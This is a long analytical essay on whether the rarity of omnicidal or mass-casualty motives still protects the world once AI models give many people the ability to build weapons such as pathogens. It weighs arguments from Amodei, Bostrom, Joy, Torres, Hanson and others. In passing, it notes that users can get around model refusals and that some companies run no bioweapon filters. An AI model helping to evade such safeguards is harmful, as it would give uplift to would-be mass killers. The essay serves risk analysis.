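# Rare Omnicidal Intent and Mass Access to Dangerous AI

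## What omnicidal intent is and why its rarity has mattered

To cause a deliberate catastrophe, a person or group needs both the motive and the ability, and few have had both. Very few people want to kill on a vast scale. Fewer still have omnicidal intent, the wish to kill every human being, oneself included. Few people have also had the training, equipment and patience to make a weapon that could kill millions, and almost none of them have wanted to use it. Artificial intelligence (AI) may give many more people that ability without changing their motives. Writers on the subject disagree about whether the rarity of the motive would then still protect the world.

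Dario Amodei sets out the claim at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He runs Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, so he is writing about the dangers of his own product. He starts from the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning in 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause enormous destruction without large facilities or rare materials. Amodei reasons that the danger from individuals stays limited as long as only highly trained people have this ability, because a disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague.

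Amodei also suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, meaning that people who have one are less likely than average to have the other. Someone able to release a plague is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a steady temperament, a promising career and a lot to lose. Amodei names three exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of the three used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability.

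Many known terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict a negative correlation between skill and motive. Amodei answers that if an attack takes great skill, the people who manage one will be skilled almost by definition, however rarely skill and motive go together. He is right, but this creates a problem for his prediction that a "substantial population" of unskilled people would attack given the chance. If only skilled people succeed, past attacks are very weak evidence of how many unskilled people would have attacked if they could. The closest thing to evidence he offers is that crimes requiring little ability, such as school shootings, do happen.

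Invented numbers can show how much of the old protection came from the scarcity of able people and how much from their being less likely to have the motive. Suppose that in a world of eight billion people, one in a million has the motive and one in a hundred thousand has the ability. That makes 8,000 people with the motive and 80,000 with the ability. If the two traits are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.08. If skilled people are ten times less likely than others to have the motive, the figure drops to about 0.008. If everyone then gained the ability, which nobody seriously expects, it would rise to 8,000. Of that millionfold increase, a factor of ten comes from losing the correlation between skill and lack of motive, and a factor of 100,000 comes from the larger number of able people. The worry therefore depends far less on Amodei's guess about the character of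 virologists than on how rare the motive is and how many people gain the ability.

### Wanting, being able, and getting help

Mass-casualty intent is the wish to kill as many people as possible, or a very large number, without necessarily wanting everyone dead. A school shooter who hopes for a record death toll has it. Omnicidal intent is the wish to kill everyone. An example would be someone ready to press a button that ended humanity, themselves included, so that nobody would be left to suffer.

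According to Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, a person who wishes for human extinction must put little value on surviving the catastrophe and must want every other human to die. Some groups have planned their own mass suicide and others have wanted the world destroyed, but Torres found no notable group that had combined the two. Most political terrorists and states don't fit this description because their goals, such as a territory, a government, or a set of laws, require living people. The finding is stronger for groups than for individuals because movements leave a record of their beliefs and actions, while a lone person may leave none.

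People without omnicidal intent could also bring about an omnicide. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, define omnicide by its outcome, the killing of all or almost all humans. They class it as intentional whenever an intent to kill lay behind it, even if the killer meant to kill only some people. They compare this with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a killer who aims at one person and kills many has murdered them all. In one of their invented scenarios, a robotics company under attack from governments releases lethal pathogens and keeps a private vaccine, partly to protect its staff and partly as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most humans die. The company wanted to survive and win, so a count of people who want everyone dead would not have included it.

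The weapon usually explains why an outcome exceeds a motive like this. A self-spreading weapon does increasing harm after release without further action by the attacker, and the standard example is a contagious pathogen. A conventional bomb kills roughly in proportion to its size and placement, so an attacker with few resources can kill relatively few people. A pathogen that passes from person to person has no such limit, and the attacker can't call it back. Amodei worries about biology more than anything else largely because such agents spread on their own, while detection, vaccination and treatment must be organised quickly across huge numbers of people.

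Empowered actors are the people or groups who could complete a catastrophic attack if they chose to. A virologist with the skill and laboratory to make a pandemic pathogen is one, even if they have no wish to harm anyone. The term leaves out motive so that one can ask separately how many such actors there are and how likely each is to attack. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, writes that few people have so far been able to end technical civilization, and that biotechnology may give similar power to thousands or millions. This forecast covers only the number of actors, and its range spans a factor of a thousand.

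Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using AI, compared with other sources of help. If someone's chance is 1 in 1,000 with textbooks and a search engine and 3 in 1,000 with an AI model, the model has tripled it. Sceptics in 2023 told Anthropic that Google already held all the necessary information. If that had been true, the uplift from written answers would have been near zero. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 his company's own measurements suggested that AI doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. But a very small chance is still very small after it triples, so an uplift figure means little without the starting chance.

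### Why counting weapons misleads

Torres calls the meeting of motive and means the "agent-tool coupling". A tool is any technology that an agent could use to achieve its ends, and an agent is any entity, whatever it is made of, that can choose its own actions. In this account, a tool causes harm only when a suitable agent uses it, deliberately or by mistake. Torres complained that scholars of human extinction had described the tools in great detail but the agents only vaguely, with words like "terrorists" and "psychopaths".

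*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) uses two imaginary worlds to illustrate why intent matters. World A has many kinds of weapon powerful enough to destroy the world, and virtually every citizen has access to them. World B has a single such weapon, and only a quarter of the population has access to it. Anyone who looks at the weapons alone would choose to live in world B. Torres then adds that peaceniks live in world A and psychopaths in world B, which makes world A the better choice.

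If the two populations are the same size, world A has about four times as many people with access. Leaving aside the variety of weapons, world A is safer only if each of its citizens is less than a quarter as likely to attack as each citizen of world B with access. Peaceniks easily meet this condition when compared with psychopaths, which is why the example is persuasive.

The real world is harder to place, because it has one mixed population. Most people resemble the citizens of world A and a few resemble those of world B, and nobody can give tools only to the first kind. Torres's other version of the story, in *Agential Risks*, describes the inhabitants of the heavily armed world as compassionate beings who "almost never resort to violence". The "almost" matters when a weapon can wipe out a species, because one exception in a population of billions could be enough, and the comparison would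 then favour the armed world less clearly. The thought experiment shows that the number of weapons alone can't settle which world is safer, but it can't establish that a mostly peaceful population is safe with such weapons.

Torres also sees no apparent connection between a person's morals and their ability to avoid mistakes, so an accident in someone's garage might still destroy world A.

### How many people use capable AI

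More than 1.2 billion people use OpenAI's ChatGPT each week and over 100 million pay for it, according to a company briefing on 2 December 2026 reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), lists OpenAI's earlier disclosures, which begin at 100 million weekly users in November 2023, so the number has grown twelvefold in about three years. Rival products have similar reach. In *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports about a billion users a month for Google's Gemini app and over a billion for Meta's assistant, and warns that monthly and weekly counts are not comparable. Many people presumably use more than one product, so the figures should not be added together either.

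A user in this sense is someone who opened the program during the week, perhaps to fix the wording of an email. Far fewer people use agents, the versions that can carry out long, multi-step tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI reported 10 million weekly users of its agent products (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates*, 2026). That was about one ChatGPT user in a hundred. The gap may well be closing, since OpenAI now includes always-running personal agents in its $20-a-month plan.

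Access to the strongest AI tools doesn't by itself make someone an empowered actor. An attack also takes materials, a place to work, months of persistence, and an AI that is good enough at the particular task and doesn't refuse to help. Anthropic trains its models to refuse such requests and runs a separate filter that blocks answers related to biological weapons. Amodei concedes that users can get around any model's refusals and that some companies run no such filter. Still, he thinks the group who might benefit is much smaller than the whole user base. In January 2026 he thought models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, a person with a science or engineering degree outside biology could complete the whole process of making a biological weapon. Stronger models have come out since then. The number of empowered actors is therefore somewhere between the small number of trained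 specialists and the billion or so chatbot users, but exactly where is disputed.

### Three positions

One position is that rarity stops protecting us once millions of people have the means to act on omnicidal intent, because in a group that large somebody will have even a very rare motive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines home biology tools that let anybody with basic training kill millions. He calls the few people who would wreck civilization even if it badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add that one motivated person with AI might do what used to take teams of experts. Amodei also holds this position.

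The opposing view is that rarity still protects us, because the people who want mass death are mostly too erratic, too impatient or too attached to other kinds of violence to finish such a project, even with expert help. Amodei calls this the best objection to his view but rejects it because he considers this protection flimsy.

Others think it is a mistake to count only malicious people, because careless people with dangerous tools may do as much harm and are much more numerous. Torres thinks that far more people might cause an extinction by accident than on purpose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of a well-meaning research team that publicly releases an AI system for biology, against the judgement of most of its peers, and so makes it available to anyone who wants a weapon.

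These positions part on questions that evidence can at least narrow:

- How likely is a given empowered actor to attack in a given year, and does that chance stay the same as the number of such actors grows? People who gain the ability from AI may be quite unlike today's specialists.
- Does a catastrophe require someone who wants everyone dead, or is a wish for a great many deaths enough?
- When a group or a trained insider has had both the wish and some of the means, how far did they get, and what stopped them?
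- Do lone attackers who want the highest toll choose the deadliest method open to them, or the one that other killers have made familiar?
- If a lethal method becomes easier to get, do more people die, or do the same people merely switch from one method to another?
- How much uplift does AI give, and does the novice or the expert get more of it?
- How does the chance of a fatal accident compare with the chance of an attack?
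- Can anyone pick out the dangerous few in advance, among millions of harmless users?

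## The case that rarity stops protecting us once millions have the means

The rarity of a destructive motive protects the world well as long as few people hold the weapon. Bostrom argues that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, a handful of such actors would be little cause for worry. Nine states had nuclear weapons when his paper came out in 2019, so at that rate the expected number of willing attackers was 0.000009. Among a hundred million people with a comparable weapon, it would be a hundred, even though the motive is just as rare. People who think rarity will stop protecting us expect technology to raise the number of holders from about nine towards about a hundred million.

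### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration follows real history up to 12 September 1933. That day the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed to read that Ernest Rutherford had called the idea of getting useful energy out of atoms "moonshine", went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way.

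Szilard would try secrecy first. He could ask the few physicists likely to stumble on the idea to stop publishing, as he did in reality. Few would agree unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Meanwhile, physics would keep advancing until any inventive science student could work out the idea.

Next Szilard would turn to the government. In reality he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, and the United States built the bomb. In Bostrom's story Roosevelt might instead ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, without being able to tell the public why. Universities close their physics departments, and the displaced staff and students try to guess what the danger is. Some guess right, and a few of them share the secret to impress a colleague. Careless employees let it slip, spies carry it abroad, and foreign scientists discover it for themselves.

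Someone who doesn't want to hurt anyone might still publish the secret out of principle, because they think the ban does more harm than good. Bostrom's example is the American magazine *The Progressive*, which published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's author, Howard Morland, defended this as resistance to a secretive nuclear establishment. Bostrom and his colleagues call the general problem the "unilateralist's curse". When many well-meaning people can each act alone, the decision falls to whoever misjudges the matter most badly.

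The remaining option is to confiscate the materials, and governments would probably find the political will to try after nuclear explosions had destroyed a few cities. But no civilization can do without metal, pieces of glass would stay scattered across the landscape for a long time, and some people would have hidden their batteries. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed, people abandon the rest, and the survivors live without glass or electricity under constant surveillance, where anyone who keeps the forbidden materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, societies break into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. Even then, the knowledge would survive or later physicists would rediscover it.

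The people who blow up the cities include nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge, and people who just want to "see what would happen". Hardly any of them need omnicidal intent. An extortionist, for example, wants money, which would be worthless if civilization collapsed. But a few hundred people who each destroy one city will ruin a civilization, even if they don't coordinate or know about each other.

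Bostrom uses his story of an easily made bomb to argue that if such a weapon existed, the usual ways of keeping dangerous things out of the wrong hands would fail one after another. The story isn't evidence that such a weapon is possible, because he stipulates that the bomb is easy to make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, some grey, and none black. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He considers it an open question whether the urn holds one, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

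### How easy, and how destructive

Bostrom's conclusion depends on the kind of world in which someone draws the black ball. He calls the present one the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. First, police can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, as the persistence of murder shows. Second, there is no reliable way to solve global problems when states see vital security interests at stake. Third, the population is large and has the full range of human motives, including those of the apocalyptic residual.

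The residual includes everyone who would use a mass-casualty weapon if they had one, whatever their motive. It is therefore larger than the group who want everyone dead, and its size depends on the weapon. More people would presumably destroy one hated city than release something that might kill their own families.

Bostrom's threshold for disaster is also well below extinction. He defines "civilizational devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent would be about 1.2 billion people today. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

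A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. Ease and destructiveness can stand in for each other here, which Bostrom shows with variations on his story:

- In "very easy nukes", anybody can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. One bomb destroys only one city, but so many people could make one that hundreds of cities would go. This is a Type-1 vulnerability.
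- In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a whole year to make a single bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Well-resourced terrorists would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks this might fall just short.
- In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same five people work for the same year, but they produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. One success anywhere is enough, so this is again a Type-1 vulnerability.

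The two moderate cases require the same amount of work from the same number of people, but hundreds of teams must succeed with the bomb and only one with the pathogen. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years in the pathogen case. He points to Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda as groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them.

"A few years" is a bold estimate for a job that takes a team. Five people with a very rare motive have to find and trust each other and keep quiet for a year, and anyone they try to recruit might call the police. Rarity therefore protects the world much better against projects that need five such people than against projects that need one. If an AI could replace the other four, as some writers on AI risk expect, the comparison with the kitchen sink would be much closer.

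### How rare the motive would have to be

Bostrom argues that if anybody could cause this kind of destruction, hundreds would. He writes that this conclusion "almost follows from the law of large numbers", given a small but appreciable chance that any randomly selected person would want to cause it. Under the law of large numbers, the share of people with a trait in a large random sample comes close to the trait's underlying probability. If the probability of wanting such destruction is one in a million, a world of eight billion will contain about 8,000 people who want it. If the probability is one in a hundred billion, the expected number is 0.08 and the world probably contains none.

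We can't learn from the theorem which of these worlds we live in. Bostrom calls it "plausible" that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment, but he offers no survey or crime statistic for the figure. He argues mainly that human character is so varied that some fraction of people will choose any given action, however immoral or self-defeating. He also points to malicious hackers, who have disabled city services for ransom and seem to act from much the same mixture of greed, ideology and curiosity as these people would. He concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a city, and he can't say how many fewer.

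The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence against this argument. The number of people who could have started a nuclear war was never as small as nine. Bostrom cites the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who claims that for much of the Cold War American leaders delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command, and that still more officers were physically able to launch without having the authority. None of these people started a nuclear war, but armed forces select, train and watch them, so their record is a poor guide to how a random member of the public would behave.

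Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe word the argument more strongly in a later *Aeon* essay, quoted in Mind Matters (2021). They call it "virtually certain" that civilization will be ruined if a means of mass killing becomes "sufficiently easy" to use. If "sufficiently easy" means easy enough that somebody in the residual would go through with it, the claim is close to true by definition. If it means easy by ordinary standards, such as a year's work for an amateur, the claim is a prediction about how persistent violent people are, and the fact that people vary widely in character doesn't establish that. Almost anyone who wanted to build a bomb would follow through if it took an afternoon, but many might give up on a project of many months.

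The chance that any given person attempts an attack may also rise. Bostrom expects the first attack to give everyone the idea, which would make later attacks more likely.

Bostrom's best point is that the exact rarity of the motive may matter surprisingly little. Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. Nobody knows beforehand whether the figure will be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and he suggests treating these as roughly equally likely. The table shows how many attackers it would take in each case to kill 15 per cent of eight billion people, if their attacks don't overlap.

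| Deaths each attacker can cause | Attackers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

If one person in a million were willing, there would be 8,000 such people, enough to devastate the world in every row of the table. Half that number would also be enough in every row. If only one in a hundred of the 8,000 managed to carry out an attack, the world would escape devastation from those 80 attackers only in the top two rows. The results would be the same with 40 attackers.

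Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. He doesn't show the calculation, but one can reconstruct it. A halving covers about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six orders of magnitude, a halving would make the difference between enough attackers and too few in roughly 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

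In a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković nevertheless proposes shrinking the residual through "antitotalitarian deradicalization and deprogramming". Such programmes might prevent much ordinary terrorism. But they would have to reach every person in the residual to protect against a weapon from the bottom row of the table, and even in the top row they would have to cut a residual of 8,000 by 85 per cent.

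All of this assumes the top row. Bostrom's reasoning starts once an average person can kill a million people, and no average person can do that now. Joy and Amodei try to answer the separate question of whether anything will make that possible.

### From Joy's "extreme individuals" to Amodei's virologist

The idea is older than Bostrom's paper. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, wrote that nuclear weapons in the twentieth century had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale work. He thought twenty-first-century weapons based on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected it to bring a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". He feared self-replication most, in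 machines as well as in organisms.

Joy was thinking of one extreme individual in particular, Kaczynski, who had gravely injured Joy's friend and fellow computer scientist David Gelernter with one of his bombs. Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He recalled Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a plague in revenge. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. Kaczynski was intelligent, patient and willing to kill, and on this view he would have done more harm if he had studied molecular biology.

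The essay has a mixed record as a forecast. Joy wrote in 2000 that the new abuses were already within reach of individuals and small groups, but in 2026 Amodei, who admires the essay, still thought that making a biological weapon took an enormous amount of expertise. Joy also thought it quite likely that the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything from individual molecules, would come within twenty years, but it didn't come in that time.

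Amodei's version of the argument fixes the weakest part of Joy's, the claim that knowledge alone is enough. It has not been enough, because some of the know-how is hard to find in writing and because complicated laboratory work goes wrong in ways that a beginner can't diagnose. Amodei worries about an AI that would work with a person of average ability for weeks or months and help them past each failure, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer fault. He is much less concerned about a fact copied from a chatbot, such as the genetic sequence of a virus.

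If AI could do this, it would break the old link between ability and motive. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill but lacks the discipline or skill would become as capable as a PhD virologist, who is unlikely to want to kill. Long training has presumably filtered out many such people, since those too unstable to carry out such a project would often have been too unstable to finish the degree. An AI tutor would let them skip the degree. Amodei adds that AI might also let existing experts do even greater damage.

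He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. He worries about the total risk across millions of people over a few years, because even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". In Bostrom's terms, he is describing something closer to bio-doom than to the kitchen-sink bomb, since the task is long and difficult but a single success would be a catastrophe.

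Amodei explains elsewhere in the essay why he fears small actors when the threat is destruction, but governments and large companies when it is a seizure of power. Someone seizing power has to overcome everybody else, while someone who only wants to destroy needs a form of attack that is much harder to stop than to carry out. Once such an attack is available, defenders have to worry about whichever attackers are most numerous.

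Better technology might also enlarge the residual by making weapons more selective. A plague that may kill its maker and everyone the maker cares about appeals to very few people. Joy thought nanotechnology could produce weapons that harmed only a certain region or a genetically distinct group, so their users would not have to be suicidal. Amodei raises a similar possibility for biology and calls the extra motive it would create "very chilling". Ethnic hatred is much more common than a wish for human extinction, so an estimate of the residual based on today's indiscriminate weapons could be too low.

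The best AI models mostly run on computers that belong to a few companies, which can refuse a request, block an answer or close an account. Bostrom's story has no such protection, because ingredients such as glass and batteries are already in every home when the danger comes to light, and nobody can recall them. Commercial pressure could weaken the protection for AI. Amodei reports that on some Anthropic models the filters against biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running the model. When he wrote, nothing required companies to have or keep such filters, and he feared that competitors would drop theirs to save money.

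Amodei also has to assume that people who have the motive and the help would carry the project through to completion. He thinks this premise is the most open to objection.

### The missing trend

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that if technology were giving small groups more power to destroy, there should have been some sign of it by then. Many people in the technology world were warning that individuals and small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes. Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of them.

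The writer Kevin Kelly and the global-risk researcher Anders Sandberg both looked for a trend in how much damage small actors can do. Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 200 or 2,000 years earlier. That seems too strong, since an airline pilot can kill everyone on board, though Kelly could answer that a pilot depends on the work of thousands of others. Sandberg plotted a standard index of how lethal weapons are in theory, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were only about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

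Bostrom can accept all of this, because he doesn't claim that the danger has been rising gradually. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the fullest explanation of why a flat record might not be reassuring. He argues that new weapons usually come from improved understanding, which helps people know where to search, rather than from chance. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American officer at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. He predicted, speaking "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off, and the record of explosions up to 1944 would have supported him.

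Nielsen, a physicist by training, also imagines a planet where such a record would mislead everyone. Its air is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and would think the idea absurd. But magnesium burns hot enough to release oxygen from carbon dioxide, so an intense spark and a little oxygen could start a self-sustaining fire that spread across the whole planet. Nobody would recognize the danger until someone understood the chemistry, and from then on anyone could start the fire.

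Nielsen thinks it is reasonable, up to a point, to argue that if ruin were that easy, it would already have happened by accident. But only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter has arisen by chance, and a person who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. He adds that such dangers also depend on circumstances that can change. Whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends partly on its hosts' immune systems, so better defences could stop a weapon from being that dangerous.

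This is a good answer to anyone who treats a calm past as proof of safety, but it gives no reason to think that Earth resembles the magnesium planet. One could defend a fear of almost any undiscovered thing the same way. Nielsen also sets out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any technology makes the end of civilization nearly inevitable, and he treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range.

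Hanson's second complaint draws on the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law". Reasoning from very unlikely and extreme scenarios may lead to bad policies, especially if people imagine only the scenarios that call for stronger government. They could as easily imagine disasters that stronger government would cause. Bostrom's remedies include mass surveillance, and he admits that he says almost nothing about their drawbacks. But Hanson is objecting to how people might respond to the danger, which has no bearing on whether one person in a million would use an easy weapon.

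Hanson's demand for data applies more strongly to Amodei's argument than to Bostrom's. A single unforeseen discovery provides no trend to measure, but AI models improve step by step, and people can test at each step how much they help. The doubling or tripling of success that Anthropic reported in 2025 begins the kind of series Hanson wanted, but it measures ability in tests, and he asked about damage done in the world. Amodei expects some delay between the first possible attack and the first real one, so a few years without an attack would not show that he was wrong.

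## The case that rarity still protects us

Sceptics generally accept that someone wants mass death, but they doubt that such a person would choose the kind of weapon Amodei fears, or would manage to make it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) separate these two doubts in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, where they calculate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the rate of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and by the severity of a success.

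Sceptics who argue from motive expect few attempts, while those who argue from ability mostly expect attempts to fail or do limited harm. AI can raise ability directly, by teaching and planning. It affects motive less directly, for example when an easier project tempts someone who would have given up on a harder one. Better AI therefore weakens the argument from motive less than the argument from ability.

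### Why a killer might not choose a plague

Amodei says the best objection to his view, and one he has rarely heard, is that an AI might be able to help with an attack that no bad actor wants to carry out. The people with the most to gain from an AI tutor are unskilled and mostly disturbed. Their behaviour is hard to predict, and they won't choose an attack just because it has become possible. A biological attack might well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit military-style fantasies. It could also take months of patience, which most disturbed people don't have.

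Each of these drawbacks would put off a different kind of killer. A man with a grudge against his school wants to hurt the people there, and an epidemic might never reach them. Someone who pictures himself as a soldier wants a gun and a battle. Anyone who hopes to survive has to worry about catching the disease. The people who remain hate humanity in general, accept their own deaths and can work steadily for months. They are presumably much rarer than violent loners as a whole, so the number of school shootings is a poor guide to how many people would start a plague.

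Amodei adds some evidence for the objection in a footnote. He observes that mass murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killers were very common in the 1970s and 1980s, then became less common as mass shootings increased in the 1990s and 2000s. No change in technology explains the shift, so he concludes that killers were copying one another. If killers choose their methods by imitation, a new weapon could go unused for a long time because no well-known killer has used it.

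More calculating attackers may also have good reason to avoid biological weapons. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience, and concludes that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't time or direct the spread of a virus, and protecting their own side takes a vaccination programme, which is hard to hide. For almost any real goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable. Olvera grants that AI makes some steps towards a biological weapon easier, but it makes the other kinds of attack easier too, so she thinks it hasn't yet much changed which one an attacker would choose.

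This is a good argument about people with limited goals, but a weapon that nobody can steer or call back suits someone who wants everyone dead.

Amodei says the whole objection offers "very flimsy protection". The motives of disturbed loners can change for any reason or none. Some attackers have already used language models, though not for biology. He adds that ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. He expects that sooner or later somebody will want to kill as many people as possible and will turn to biology to do it.

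The hijackers are a good answer to the point about patience, but an organisation selected, trained and paid them, so they are weak evidence of whether a loner with a chatbot would keep going for months. The fashion argument also works against the sceptics, because a fashion that changed once without any new technology can change again. But any motive that has some chance of arising will arise "sooner or later". It matters a great deal whether the wait is five years or five thousand, and Amodei gives no estimate beyond his sense that the risk is serious over "a few years" and millions of people.

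Of the four drawbacks, AI most directly reduces the need for patience. With a better AI tutor, people would fail less often and finish sooner, so more of those who lack patience would complete the project. But a better tutor wouldn't change whether a plague suits someone's fantasies.

### Groups that need people alive

Jenkins is the source of the saying that terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. In the 1970s, when many people feared that terrorists would acquire nuclear weapons, he argued in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976) that terrorism is mostly not mindless violence, and that mass casualties don't serve terrorists' goals and could turn the population against them. He therefore rated a nuclear explosion, or the deliberate spread of toxic nuclear material, among the least likely threats, and thought terrorists might consider hoaxes and minor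 incidents instead.

An armed group usually needs other people to stay alive. It wants a government to give way, and it needs supporters to hide its members, fund it and join it. A few deaths may help by frightening the government and attracting attention, but past some point more deaths drive supporters away, and a contagious disease would kill supporters too. Torres notes that the Irish Republican Army could hardly reclaim Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity. The Islamic State likewise needed a Middle East to rule. Torres extends the point to North Korea, whose leaders would find it harder to control large territories if a nuclear winter destroyed the harvests.

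This restraint can hold even when the supporters are imaginary. The Israel Democracy Institute's *An Incremental Tyranny* describes earlier terrorists who carried out bombings for a theoretical worldwide revolution, on behalf of a vaguely defined "oppressed people." They still limited their violence because they cared about their self-image and the people they believed they represented.

States have shown similar restraint. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union had an enormous biological weapons programme but never used the weapons in military operations. The article attributes states' restraint partly to disgust at such weapons and the danger that they would backfire on the user, but warns that this reasoning is becoming outdated in critical ways.

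Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) also argue in *Existential Terrorism* that it is currently much harder for one person to destroy humanity than for several people working together, and that the members of a group would mostly have to share the motive. People often join armed groups because of a relative, a lover or a taste for excitement, but few would go along with the end of the world for those reasons. The group would need an ideology that demanded it, and there are far fewer such ideologies than strange individuals. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause harm on this scale in the near to medium term.

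However, they consider it "almost certain" that, among eight billion people, a few individuals will come to see human extinction as a way to solve their problems or fulfil their ambitions. Rarity still protects us because these individuals would need to find others who agree. That protection depends on how much one person can do alone, so, as with Bostrom's five-person teams, it would weaken if an AI could replace the missing colleagues.

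The strategic argument also assumes that terrorists act strategically. In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern draws on research on terrorist groups to argue that they are generally ineffective and often sabotage themselves, and that terrorism is a form of socialization or status-seeking. If so, we can't count on a group to avoid mass killing just because it would hurt the group's cause. But people who join for company and status need other people alive. This gives them a different reason for restraint, though neither reason applies to a loner who wants no company.

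Some groups welcome the end of the world, and Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring it about. Others would spare their own supporters but not their enemies. In a passage that Deseret News quotes in *Why are there so few Muslim terrorists?*, the sociologist Charles Kurzman says that the Islamist terrorists who see the United States as their mortal enemy would like to kill as many Americans as possible. Concern for their own supporters would keep them from using a weapon only if they expected it to spread beyond America. Even Jenkins thought the chance of a serious nuclear incident might gradually rise as nuclear facilities multiplied and technical knowledge spread.

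### Attacks that need only a car

*The Missing Martyrs* (Kurzman, 2011) opens with an attack a few steps from Kurzman's office at the University of North Carolina. In early 2006, Mohammad Taheri-Azar, a recent graduate, drove a rented car towards a plaza where students were having lunch, planning to kill as many of them as possible. A manual for Islamist terrorists that appeared online the same year listed fourteen simple tools that anyone could use, including cars and fire. Kurzman asks why there are so few Islamist terrorists if the means are as common as cars and there are more than a billion Muslims in the world.

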